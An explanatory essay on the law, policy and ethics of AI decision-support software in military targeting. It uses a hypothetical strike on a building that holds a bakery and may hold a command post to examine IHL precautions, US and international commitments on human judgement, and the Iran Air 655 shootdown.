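# Ethical, Legal and Moral Limits on AI-Supported Military Decisions

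## How AI enters a targeting decision, and which norms apply

An AI decision support system is software that uses artificial intelligence to gather, combine or analyse information and propose targets or actions, while the formal decision stays with a person. Armed forces use such systems to search drone video for vehicles, suggest which buildings might house an enemy headquarters, and draft plans for a commander to choose from. Governments that field them promise that people will keep exercising judgement over the use of force. The meaning of that promise depends on where in the process the software is used and which rules apply at that point.

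Unlike a decision support system, an autonomous weapon system selects and attacks targets with no further human decision once someone has activated it. Law and policy debates focused on such weapons for about a decade, but the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) consultation report *Artificial intelligence and Related Technologies in Military Decision-Making* describes a growing awareness that military uses of AI extend much further. Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, follows the usual distinction that decision support by definition leaves the final decision to a human operator. This definition settles who gives approval, but not how much that person contributes to the decision. Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, object to treating these systems as harmless aids.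 They argue that the software now takes part in identifying, selecting and nominating targets, and may displace people from legally significant decisions.

*Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) traces decision support to the 1970s, when it ran on elaborate decision trees. Machine learning has since replaced much of the hand-crafting with patterns that a program extracts from data. The paper advises against the blanket term "AI" because a model that spots tanks in a video feed fails in different ways from a language model that drafts a briefing, and an objection to one may not apply to the other. Some products combine several kinds of model. As the paper describes it, Palantir's MetaConstellation takes in satellite images, radar, acoustic sensors, ship-tracking signals and social media posts. Vision models then track objects, language models search text for hostile actors,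 and an analyst can query the whole system in plain English.

### From a commander's aim to a strike

Armed forces choose targets through a routine called the targeting cycle. NATO's targeting doctrine of November 2021, *AJP-3.9*, divides it into six phases. This section illustrates them with a hypothetical three-storey building at the edge of an occupied town. The building has a bakery on the ground floor, and enemy officers may be running a command post upstairs.

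The targeting cycle begins with the commander's aims and guidance. NATO's governing council approves broad sets of targets, such as enemy command and control, and the commander decides what effect an attack on them should have. Software can already help at this stage by generating and ranking courses of action, but a building used as a command post is of interest only because people have decided that command posts are important.

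The next step is target development, where AI has made the greatest difference. A program combines radio traffic from the neighbourhood, a drone image of a new antenna on the roof, and a record of motorcycles arriving at night. It scores the building 0.91 as a probable command post. The result is a target nomination, a proposal for possible attack that staff have not yet checked. Intelligence staff assess the accuracy of the file, and a validation board of operations, intelligence and legal staff decides whether the building goes on the joint target list. They also check it against the no-strike list of objects that law or policy protects. The bakery is not on that list. Being on the target list does not in itself permit an attack, and NATO's doctrine states that the word "target" does not make an engagement lawful.

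In the third phase, capabilities analysis, planners match a weapon to the target and estimate the harm to civilians. A program can compare bombs, fuses and angles of attack far faster than a person with tables. For the building, it proposes a small bomb at three in the morning. It predicts no civilian deaths because its population model treats shops as empty at night, which leaves out bakers who start work at two.

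The commander then decides, and an approved entry on the prioritised list becomes a formal order to attack. In the fifth phase, a subordinate headquarters plans and carries out the mission. Software may track movement around the building until the bomb is released, and the crew must still be able to call off the attack. In the final phase, assessment, analysts compare images from before and after, track civilian casualties, and recommend whether to strike again. AI can speed up the comparison, but if someone wrongly records the ruin as a destroyed command post, a later version of the program can learn the mistake from that record.

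Not every attack goes through the full targeting process. Deliberate targeting handles known targets on a schedule, while dynamic targeting handles those that turn up during current operations, usually within 24 hours. In a sudden fight there may be time for neither. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Legal Support to Joint Operations* (2018) does not require a clearance board or a formal damage estimate for such combat engagements, though the duty to take adequate precautions remains. The number of targets also strains the process. *Modern Targeting in European Militaries* (2026), from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI) in London, mentions a European general who wants to identify 3,000 targets a day, or one every 29 seconds. If a lawyer spent ten minutes on each, the reviews would take 500 hours a day and require more than sixty lawyers working eight-hour shifts.

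### Distinction, and what a score of 0.91 means

International humanitarian law, which limits how wars are fought, sets the tests for whether the building may be attacked. The main treaty is Additional Protocol I of 1977, which supplements the Geneva Conventions. Not every ally has joined it, but many of its targeting rules also bind states as customary law.

Distinction is the duty to attack only combatants, civilians taking a direct part in hostilities, and military objectives. Queguiner locates the basic rule in Article 48. Under Article 52(2), an object is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and destroying it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A bakery housing a working command post would pass on grounds of use. If doubt remains about an object that normally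 serves civilians, it is presumed not to contribute to military action.

A score of 0.91 does not by itself show how much doubt remains. Suppose the program scans 20,000 buildings, of which 100 house command posts. It finds 90 of them and wrongly flags 199 of the other 19,900 buildings, or 1 per cent. Only 90 of its 289 nominations, or 31 per cent, are then correct. With a stricter cut-off, it might find only 60 command posts and wrongly flag one ordinary building in a thousand. About 80 buildings would then be nominated, 75 per cent of them correctly, but 40 command posts would be missed. Somebody has to choose between these settings and weigh the lives of people in wrongly flagged buildings against missed military targets.

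Wolf breaks verification into stages and shows that each can go wrong in its own way. People first decide which classes of object count as lawful targets, and he finds little sign that states want AI for that. They then choose a method for sorting objects into the class, choose the features to look for, and do the sorting. If the target's location is unknown, someone must also identify and locate it. For the building, the weak point is the choice of features, because a rooftop antenna and motorcycles at night fit both a command post and a bakery that has delivery riders and a mobile phone mast.

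Planners can apply the law correctly and still strike the wrong building if they misidentify it. In 1999 NATO bombed the Chinese Embassy in Belgrade because its planners had mistaken it for a different building, not because anyone had concluded that embassies were lawful targets.

### Precautions and proportionality

Article 57 sets out specific duties to protect civilians. Its first paragraph requires constant care to spare them in all military operations. *Principle of precautions*, from CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Estonia, adds that greater risk requires greater care. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target. They must choose means and methods that avoid or at least minimise incidental harm, and call off an attack if the target turns out not to be military or the harm would be excessive. They must also warn civilians where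 circumstances permit. If several targets offer a similar advantage, they must choose the one that endangers civilians least.

Which precautions planners must take depends on what "feasible" means. It is usually read as practicable or practically possible, taking into account both humanitarian and military considerations. Wolf treats a precaution as feasible when its humanitarian benefit outweighs its military disadvantage. Most rules of war don't allow this kind of weighing; a state can't, for example, cite expense to justify deliberately bombing civilian objects. Another drone flight over the building would take two hours and might show sacks of flour going in at two in the morning. If the officers upstairs are likely to stay until the following night, planners seem to have little reason to skip the flight, but the answer is less clear if the officers are packing to leave.

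Wolf extends the duty to every stage, including the decision to use software at all. Using human analysts could be a precaution if they misjudge fewer civilian buildings, even though they are slower and can process fewer targets. He bases this on the duty's purpose, since careful legal work would protect nobody if sloppy identification could lawfully undo it. That seems right, but Article 57(2)(a) addresses "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and an engineer who set the cut-off a year earlier in another country does not obviously belong to that group.

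The proportionality rule in Articles 51(5)(b) and 57(2)(a)(iii) prohibits an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. It applies only once the building has qualified as a military objective. Suppose the drone flight has corrected the estimate to two dead bakers and a wrecked bakery that feeds part of the town, while the attack would disrupt an enemy brigade for perhaps six hours. There is no common unit for comparing the two. The damage estimate covers only part of the civilian harm, so NATO's doctrine treats it as an aid to the commander's judgement, not a replacement for it.

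In practice, numbers govern part of the process. NATO's council authorises a permitted level of collateral damage for each operation, and commanders delegate portions of that authority downwards. Suppose a colonel may approve strikes with up to five expected civilian deaths. The bakery case, with two expected deaths, falls within that limit, so the colonel may sign. Under the doctrine, however, the colonel must still judge whether two deaths are excessive for six hours of confusion. HCSS's *Proportionality under Pressure* (2025), a policy note from a research centre in The Hague, describes a logic of quantification that turns complex legal and ethical judgements into numeric thresholds. On a busy night, the colonel could mistake the authority to approve the strike for a finding that the bakers' deaths would be proportionate.

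### Does the software itself need a legal review?

Those rules apply when somebody plans an attack. Article 36 applies earlier, when a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new "weapon, means or method of warfare". The state must then determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. In Britain, service lawyers at a doctrine centre in Shrivenham normally do this work, according to the Ministry of Defence.

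Whether the duty covers software that only gives advice is disputed, and Wolf points to a 2020 article on the question by the legal scholar Klaudia Klonowska. The narrow reading relies on the ordinary meaning of the words. The program that nominated the bakery cannot injure anyone, nobody treats a map or a pair of binoculars as a weapon, and a loose definition might cover every spreadsheet at headquarters. The broad reading rests on the phrase "method of warfare". An army that lets a program pick candidates out of 20,000 buildings has changed how it fights, and a flaw in the program can lead it to drop a lawful bomb on the wrong building. The text does not settle which reading is correct. The case for review looks stronger for a program that nominates targets than for one that tidies up reports, which is a reason to debate what a program does rather than whether it counts as "AI".

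A review before purchase is the natural time to ask how often the program mistakes a bakery for a command post, and whose buildings it was tested on. If Article 36 does not apply, Wolf's reading of Article 57 still requires much of the same inquiry, since planners can hardly compare methods of verification without knowing their error rates. But that inquiry then falls to people preparing an attack, who have less time and probably less access to the developer. A single review would not be enough either, because developers can retrain these systems as conditions change, and the lawyers will have examined only the earlier version.

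### May we, should we, and can I answer for it?

In British practice, whether to strike a lawful target is a separate policy question. A target clearance board must include at least a qualified targeting specialist, a legal adviser and a policy adviser. According to Summers (2026), in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, the legal adviser considers "could we strike it" under international law, and the policy adviser answers "should we?"

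The policy adviser has no fixed rule to apply. Summers points out that a lawful strike can anger a third party whose support is necessary for a settlement, split a coalition, or make local people stop cooperating with the attacker. In the invented town, the baker's brother sits on the council and is negotiating safe passage for an aid convoy, so the adviser recommends waiting a week. None of this affects whether the building is a military objective, and there would be no reason for a program that detects antennas and motorcycles to include the brother in its file.

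UK Ministry of Defence policy may impose tighter limits than the law does. A commander who finds them too tight can ask for a change, but cannot ask to relax a legal obligation. NATO guidance may likewise be stricter than the law of armed conflict, but never more permissive.

Professional ethics belongs alongside policy, though it concerns conduct more than strategy. It covers the standards a service expects of its members, such as candour about weak evidence and restraint when an order leaves room for it. Under British doctrine, legal advisers should have the "moral courage" to give unwelcome advice. An analyst who suspects the motorcycles belong to delivery riders has a professional duty to say so, even when the file looks complete and the board meets in ten minutes.

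Personal morality concerns whether the commander can answer for the strike. A commander may accept that the strike is lawful and would be useful, and still think it wrong to kill two bakers for six hours of confusion at an enemy headquarters. The law of armed conflict permits attacks on military objectives but does not generally require them, so a commander with discretion can decline. An officer under orders has less freedom, and a private objection does not by itself make an order unlawful. No board has a member assigned to this question, and advisers cannot settle it on the commander's behalf. British doctrine leaves the decision with the commander however good the advice.

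### Where a recommendation can shape the answer

Several of the questions about the building are factual, such as whether there is a command post upstairs and how many people are at the ovens at three in the morning. Software can help answer these questions, and testers can check its answers against known cases, at least until a strike destroys the evidence. Whether the expected civilian harm would be excessive and whether it would be wiser to wait a week also depend on values. Two well-informed officers can agree on every fact and still disagree about these questions, and no later observation will show which of them was right.

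Many of the hard questions involve both facts and value judgements. The likelihood that the building houses a command post is a factual question, but deciding how high it must be before anyone may bomb the building requires a value judgement. The cut-off in the program provisionally sets that threshold before the file reaches a person. Feasibility also involves both, because the time needed for another drone flight can be measured, but someone must still judge whether protecting two bakers justifies taking two hours.

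A recommendation can therefore influence a judgement even though people formally make it. Wood and colleagues raise framing effects, the finding that people choose differently when the same facts are worded differently. A file headed "command post, 0.91" encourages the board to look for reasons against a strike, whereas one headed "bakery, possible command post upstairs" starts from civilian use, which the law presumes in cases of doubt. The choice of options also matters. A program that offers three bombs and two times of attack leaves out waiting, unless someone designed it to include that option. Ranking can also influence decisions when staff have time for only the top forty entries. Automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants, would strengthen all of these effects.

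Summers goes further, arguing that earlier technologies informed a human decision while AI "reaches the verdict itself". That overstates the program's role in the bakery case. It produced a score, recommended a weapon and estimated civilian deaths, but the commander could still discover the flour by sending the drone back. However, a file that predicts no civilian deaths gives the commander no reason to request that flight.

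## What states have promised about human judgement and accountability

International humanitarian law has no specific rule on how developers must test a population model like the one that overlooked the bakers, or on what the colonel must be able to see on the screen. Governments have filled in some of this detail, but almost always through political commitments or through internal orders that their authors can rewrite. These texts differ on whether they cover software that only gives advice.

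### The American directive and the principles of 2020

The oldest of these texts is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012. The latest public version is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive binds the Pentagon's organisations, including the military services and combatant commands, but not allies or other American agencies.

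That phrase comes with concrete duties. Testers must check that a system works in realistic conditions against an enemy who takes countermeasures. Relevant personnel must be able to audit and explain the technology and its data sources, and the interface must be easy for trained operators to understand. Three senior officials must also approve most new autonomous weapon systems before formal development and again before fielding, though the deputy secretary can waive this review for urgent military need. If these duties had applied to the program that nominated the bakery, testers would have had to try it against decoy antennas, and the validation board could have traced the score of 0.91 to one antenna and some motorcycles.

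They probably would not have applied. The directive excludes systems "that are not weapon systems", and it relies on the Pentagon's dictionary, which defines a weapon system as a weapon together with the related equipment it needs to be self-sufficient. A targeting program at headquarters probably falls outside that definition, because a crew can drop a bomb without it. But the directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon system includes "cuing potential targets to operators", provided that an operator still selects what to engage. The same pattern-recognition software could therefore be covered by the weapons rules in an armed drone but not on a headquarters server. Even in the drone, it would not need the senior review, which does not apply to weapons that are only semi-autonomous.

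The Pentagon's five AI principles, which the secretary of defense adopted in February 2020, are broader because they cover AI in general, in combat and outside it. They require AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Personnel must use appropriate judgement and care, remain responsible for the AI, take deliberate steps against unintended bias, and understand the technology well enough for their role. Each system must have well-defined uses, be tested within those uses throughout its life, and have a way to be switched off if it behaves in unintended ways. By this standard, a program tested only on military camps should not be scoring buildings in a market town. However, the principles do not name an official who must confirm that a program meets the standard before it goes into use.

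On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered a review every year after that. No new version appears to have become public by early December, so the 2023 text remains the best available guide to American policy, although the memorandum also provides for a classified annex.

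Parts of the memorandum cover advisory software. It requires every AI system that the national security agencies adopt to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and the agencies to develop standard testing methods. Despite its broader title, the accountability clause makes commanders answerable only for obligations concerning censorship, ideological bias, unlawful surveillance and the civil liberties of Americans, and does not mention targeting. The memorandum never uses the words "human judgment".

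The same document rescinded President Biden's National Security Memorandum 25 of October 2024 and its accompanying guidance, which had covered situations similar to the bakery case. The guidance barred agencies from using AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike unless they had rigorously tested the system and had the estimates overseen by trained staff who took responsibility for them. Its removal matters more for decision support than the delay to the directive does, because the directive hardly applied to such software.

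Officials sometimes describe the directive as stricter than it is. In NOTUS's June 2026 news report *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a defence official says that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". The directive does not require this, and it sets out how autonomous weapon systems can be approved. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* explains that human judgement in this sense does not require manual control of the weapon and can consist of earlier decisions about how, when, where and why to use it.

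### Declarations that any state may join

In February 2023 the United States issued an international version of its principles, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which it revised that November. Nearly sixty states had endorsed it by the end of 2024, but China and Russia had not. The declaration has no legal force, but it covers more than weapons, since the State Department described military AI as including decision support systems. Endorsing states accept that senior officials should oversee high-consequence uses and that military AI should operate within a responsible human chain of command and control. They also accept that people who use AI, or approve its use, should have enough training to understand its limits, make judgements informed by context and resist automation bias.

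That training clause fits the case of the colonel with the bakery file better than anything in Directive 3000.09. It is hard to tell how much weight Washington still gives the clause, because the White House memorandum neither withdraws the declaration nor mentions it.

A separate series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) began in The Hague in the same week of February 2023. About sixty states, including the United States and China, endorsed a "call to action" affirming that people remain responsible and accountable for decisions made with military AI. Israel attended but did not sign, and the organisers had not invited Russia.

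The second summit, in Seoul in September 2024, produced a more specific "blueprint for action". It listed decision support in combat operations among the uses of AI that deserve particular attention. It also called for appropriate human involvement, including measures on human judgement and control over the use of force, and ruled out transferring responsibility to machines. Sixty-one states endorsed it, but China declined to do so.

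At the third REAIM summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 states present signed the twenty principles. The signatories included Britain, France, Germany, South Korea and Ukraine, but not the United States or China, the leading military AI powers. The principles affirmed human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and encouraged clear chains of command, risk assessments and testing. They also encouraged states to share information about their national oversight where security allowed. None of the three REAIM documents is binding, so the United States broke no obligation by declining to sign the third after endorsing the first two.

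### Two tracks at the United Nations

In 2019, the member states of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers, endorsed eleven guiding principles developed by their Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons. The United States, Russia and China all took part, giving the principles broad support that the REAIM texts have lost. Under the principles, humans must remain responsible for decisions on the use of weapons systems, because accountability cannot pass to machines, and states must operate such systems within a responsible chain of human command and control. The principles are not binding, and states wrote them for a debate about autonomous weapons, although the phrase "decisions on the use of weapons systems", taken alone, would include a colonel's decision to bomb a building on a program's advice.

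The group has since drafted elements of a possible new instrument. Its 2024 and 2025 drafts described a lethal autonomous weapon system, roughly, as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify or select a target and engage it without human intervention in those tasks. They called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", with limits on the types of target and on the duration, area and scale of an operation. The colonel's signature is a human intervention, so the bakery program falls outside this description, however little the colonel knows about it.

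Forty-two states told the group in September 2025 that they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft, a statement that The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, also noted. The decision fell to the convention's review conference, which met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026. Before the conference, *Regulating 'Killer Robots'* (Travers, 2026) described it as a discussion of what could form the basis of a future instrument. Halfway through the week, 98 states favoured binding rules, according to a tally by the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

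The convention works by consensus, so the majority could not decide the matter alone. The law professor Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, reports that the 128 parties could not agree on a specific mandate to negotiate a legally binding instrument. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes this to opposition from the United States and Russia. As of December 2026, the draft therefore has no legal force, and the parties are not negotiating under the convention to give it any.

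The UN General Assembly has opened a separate track for the rest of military AI. In December 2024 it adopted a resolution from the Netherlands and South Korea that asked the Secretary-General to collect states' views, with a specific focus on areas other than lethal autonomous weapons. Decision support is an obvious candidate for that focus. A further resolution in 2025 led to informal exchanges in Geneva in June 2026, where delegates could discuss decision-support systems but had no mandate to negotiate commitments. The Assembly's resolutions are only recommendations, and this track has no draft text. The UN body that does have one deals only with weapons.

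### What the wordings would require of the colonel

If the colonel were reviewing the bakery file, the Department of Defense directive's phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" would mainly affect the people who designed the system. They must make judgement possible, but the phrase does not require the colonel to exercise it. The colonel could sign after twenty seconds and still meet the standard, provided the system allowed a longer look. However, another clause of the directive requires people who authorise the use of these weapons to act with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war.

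The vague word "appropriate" can reasonably be defended, because no precise rule would suit both a ship's crew facing a salvo of missiles and a planning staff with a day to spare. Michael Horowitz, the former official whose job was to update the directive in 2022, told NOTUS that the current version was meant to adapt to new technologies. But when a strike goes wrong, an investigator has no fixed standard for judging what the commander did.

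"Context-appropriate human judgement and control" adds the idea of limits on the operation itself. The colonel would approve an attack on this building tonight, which the crew could call off, but would not give a week's approval to attack anything the program labels a command post. Context also affects how long to spend checking the target, so the case for another drone flight would depend, as under the feasibility test, on how soon the officers upstairs are likely to leave.

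Many campaigners and some governments prefer the phrase "meaningful human control", which appears in neither the American directive nor the 2019 principles. It is the most demanding of these wordings because it requires the colonel to have enough understanding, time and power to shape or stop the strike. A colonel with ten minutes to review forty files has fifteen seconds for each and would fail that test. But the phrase was developed for weapons that fire without further approval. With advisory software, the colonel can always refuse, and an army could cite that ability as proof of control. The phrase only helps in the bakery case if control includes access to the evidence behind the recommendation.

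A "responsible chain of command" establishes who answers for the strike. The White House memorandum defines the chain of command as a "properly designated succession of individuals" exercising authority to accomplish a lawful objective, but the definition does not cover how well those individuals must understand their tools. The staff could meet this standard without anyone questioning the score, as long as the colonel held the delegated authority and the log recorded the approval. The requirement is still useful because it gives an investigator a named person to start with and prevents the colonel from answering that the machine decided.

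For this file, the training clause in the Political Declaration might help more than any of these phrases, because an officer who has learned how little a high score proves has a reason to send the drone back.

### How much does advisory software escape?

Critics say that states' strictest promises apply to weapons and leave advisory software largely uncovered. This claim is well supported for enforceable procedures. The Pentagon's senior review applies only to autonomous weapons, and its detailed testing rules apply only to weapon systems. The UN expert group's draft is also limited to weapons. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research centre CSIS, proposes treating the software that links detection to attack as a weapon system in its own right, and accepts that this would require a new definition. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*,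 favours a more modest update, but also sees the lack of agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means as a gap.

Changing the definition would not be enough to make the directive fit. Much of it aims to prevent an "unintended engagement", which means force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to attack, as when a missile turns towards the wrong vehicle. In the bakery case, the crew hits the building the colonel chose, but the colonel was wrong about what it was. The directive's safeguards, such as deactivating the system or ending the engagement, come too late to correct a false belief that everyone in the chain shares. This is so even if the strike could be called unintended because the colonel meant to attack a command post.

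Existing norms cover decision-support software, so the claim that it is "uncovered" goes too far if it means that none apply. International humanitarian law binds commanders whatever software they use, and the 2020 principles, the Political Declaration and the Seoul blueprint all apply to decision support too. But they set out no procedure for checking the software. For example, nobody has to certify that the population model counts night workers, and no board outside the program's own chain of command has to see the error rates before the first strike.

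Some difference in treatment between autonomous weapons and advisory software is defensible. No person checks the targets an autonomous weapon selects, so the check has to come before anyone fields it. A target that advisory software nominates still has to pass intelligence staff, a lawyer and a commander, though they can find mistakes only if they have enough time and information. Flaws in advisory software can also have wider effects. A flaw in one missile's software affects missiles of that type, while a flaw in a headquarters platform can affect every kind of strike planned on it. The later human checks might justify exempting advisory software from the three-official review, but they don't justify exempting it from realistic testing.

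Some American legislators have begun to treat autonomous weapons and AI decision support systems together. In a letter to the defence secretary on 12 June 2026, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked how the revised directive would prevent friendly fire caused by autonomous weapons or by "targeting recommendations produced by AI-enabled decision support systems". He also asked which civilian harm staff were responsible for the risks of both. He had received no answer when NOTUS spoke to him the following week.

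A Senate bill would go further by putting part of the promise into law. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the committee approved the measures, which had not reached the Senate floor when NOTUS described them in June. They would forbid the military to plan attacks with AI without "appropriate levels of human judgment", and decision-support systems are used for this planning. The bill does not define that judgement, so a court or inspector applying it to the bakery case would still have to decide whether twenty seconds with the file was enough.

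## The view that existing law is enough and AI can help forces obey it

Many government and military lawyers would say existing law is enough to show that twenty seconds with the bakery file was too short. The colonel already has a duty to do everything feasible to verify a target, whether the nomination came from a program, an informant or a sergeant with binoculars. Sari and Evans (2026), in *The military use of AI and the law of armed conflict*, call the law "technology-agnostic" because most of its rules apply whatever equipment an army uses. They add that its drafters left it general on purpose. For example, the rule on warning civilians doesn't define an "effective" warning, because nobody could list in advance every situation in which a commander might have to give one.

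Most states agree that international law applies to military AI. The General Assembly resolution of December 2024 affirms that it applies throughout the technology's life cycle, and 159 states voted for the resolution, with two against and five abstaining. According to Sari and Evans, a commander who hands a task to a machine still has a duty to obey the law. In a report by ABC 17 News, the law professor Corn describes the practical test as confidence that a system will operate "within the bounds of what the law allows in targeting".

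The United States' *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), part of the American case at the UN, describes the key issue as "ensuring that machines help effectuate the intention of commanders". If the commander intends to obey the law and the weapon does what the commander intends, its use should be lawful. The Mitchell Institute (2024), an American air power research centre, argues that Pentagon policy already contains the rules UN members have called for. Both arguments concern autonomous weapons, and the point about intention applies poorly to advisory software, where the danger is that the commander will act on a mistaken belief.

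For decision support, the view depends more on a second claim, that AI can improve what commanders believe. Supporters compare AI with real people in war, who may be tired, frightened or in a hurry. NATO's planners, for example, mistook the Chinese Embassy in Belgrade for another building without any AI involved. The United States' paper *Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* (2020) argues that using technology's opportunities can matter as much as reducing its risks. Deptula, in *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons*, goes further and calls overregulation counterproductive, since well-designed weapons could make the use of force more ethical.

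*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) says less about the law itself but explains what goes wrong, according to this view. It treats the fear that decision support will erode legal compliance as mostly a fear of human error, which training can reduce. It makes an exception for an army whose own procedures require staff to follow recommendations without thinking.

### Protective uses, proposed and proven

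*Emerging Technologies and Civilian Harm Mitigation*, by the American defence research organisation CNA, draws on more than 2,000 real instances of civilian harm. It identifies twelve pathways to such harm and concludes that AI could at least partly mitigate all of them. That conclusion is a judgement about what AI tools might have done.

Wider checks of intelligence have the best record of actual use. The Maven Smart System, the US military's AI-supported intelligence and targeting platform, combines data from many sources. Kahn and colleagues recount that twenty people in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used it to match the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 people during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. This is good evidence that Maven saved labour, but it doesn't show whether fewer civilians died. That would depend on what the Army did with the analysts it no longer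 needed. If some of them looked for evidence that a suspected command post was really a bakery, Maven would have helped protect civilians.

The Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict* describes applications that engineers have designed to detect people passing through a target area, recognise the symbols on humanitarian buildings, and pause an attack when they find either. It gives no results from combat. In the invented town, such a tool might detect the bakers arriving at two in the morning, but it would find no symbol on the bakery because bakeries don't carry one.

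The United States' *Agenda item 5(d)* (2020) lists better estimates of harm and greater awareness of civilians on the battlefield as possible benefits. Armed forces already calculate expected damage with software, so the open question is whether AI makes the estimates more accurate. To find out, a force would have to investigate many strikes and compare predicted deaths with actual deaths. The United States' *Humanitarian benefits of emerging technologies in the area of lethal autonomous weapon* (2018) says it draws on existing state practice but still describes the benefits as "potential".

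Keeping records for later review is the only protective use with a long public history. Investigators used a warship's data tapes to reconstruct the most-cited accident in this debate, decades before Maven.

### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes was in a gunfight with Iranian small boats when an Airbus airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport shared by civilian and military aircraft. Seven minutes later the cruiser fired two missiles at the airliner, killing about 290 people. The ship's Aegis system combined radar, computers and missiles. Kahn and colleagues use the case to illustrate algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's output even when it is right. On their account, Aegis "correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner" and the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification. They took the claim from CSET's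 *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, which Kahn wrote with two colleagues in 2024. The Stanley Center gives the opposite account, in which Aegis mistook the airliner for a fighter and the crew trusted the system too much.

Neither version fits the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), which Rear Admiral William Fogarty led. The tapes show the aircraft climbing steadily and sending only a Mode III signal, a transponder reply that both civilian and military aircraft use. The sensor data were therefore accurate, but Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote that Aegis "was never advertised as being capable of identifying the type of aircraft". Identifying the aircraft was still a human decision. Its first designation on board the ship was "unidentified assumed hostile", and CSET's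 own table of Aegis functions shows that the user assigns an identity in manual mode.

The airliner was labelled a fighter because a person misread a badly designed control. An identification supervisor selected the aircraft at take-off and queried its transponder, but the control unit's range setting didn't follow the target, so the unit kept receiving signals from near the airport for almost 90 seconds. It picked up a military code, possibly from a plane on the ground. The crew associated that code with Iranian F-14s, and the supervisor attached it to the airliner.

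Another member of the team then began reporting that the aircraft was descending, although the readout at that station showed it climbing. The captain's air defence adviser passed on the warning without checking his own readout. Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person under stress distorts new data to fit what he already believes. Fogarty also allowed for a more ordinary explanation, that the crewman had called out decreasing distances and others heard them as altitudes. The captain had less than a minute to decide. Crowe doubted that the altitude report was decisive, while General George Crist of Central Command thought it might have been pivotal.

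Kahn and colleagues are therefore right about the altitude but wrong about the identification. The air-defence adviser came close to describing algorithm aversion when he testified that data "doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people". But there was no machine assessment for him to overrule. If he had read the display, he would have seen a climbing aircraft of unknown type that was heading for the ship and ignoring its warnings.

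Cox (2018), in *The Fog of War*, a US Navy history, reports that Commander David Carlson, on the nearby frigate USS Sides, watched the aircraft climb, saw no sign of a fighter's radar, and judged it to be an airliner. He didn't report this because he assumed that Aegis gave the Vincennes a better picture than he had. Cox also blames a reused track number. The captain asked about 4474, which the computer had by then given to an American jet that really was descending. Fogarty's summary lists the airliner as 4131 from the moment of detection, so this part of Cox's account is less certain.

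The case supports the claim that frightened people misread good data, but it gives no example of an algorithm judging better than people. It also suggests that training is only part of the remedy, since Fogarty recommended not just more training for operators but also showing altitude on the large screens and adding a transponder control that follows the selected target. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) uses the Vincennes as one of four accidents to show how flaws in software development and procurement contribute to disasters. As for the commander's continuing responsibility, Fogarty recommended no disciplinary action, and the defense secretary had the only letter of censure withdrawn.

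### What the view asks of armed forces

The view that existing law is enough is demanding if taken seriously. Sari and Evans test it on a training card from the British defence ministry's laboratory. In its scenario, a commander launches an urgent strike on the advice of an AI system, the system's data on civilian movements turn out to be flawed, and the strike causes excessive civilian harm. The card calls this a "tragic outcome", but Sari and Evans say it may be a violation of the law.

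They say a commander can lawfully either rely on the system, with good reason to believe that it performs this particular task to the standard the law requires, or have staff review the underlying evidence. Acting on the recommendation without such assurance would be "no better than flipping a coin". A commander who takes either route and considers whatever other information is reasonably available has met the duty to verify, even if civilians die unexpectedly.

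Commanders may rely on engineers, testers and trainers instead of testing the software themselves, provided those people have done the work and the results reach headquarters. For the bakery, the colonel would need the program's error rates for towns like this one, and a legal adviser would need to understand them well enough to object. The figures would also have to be recent, since performance can fall when conditions change or the enemy learns to deceive the system. Even then, as Sari and Evans point out, there is no agreement on whether a high level of certainty means a score of 0.72, 0.81 or 0.98.

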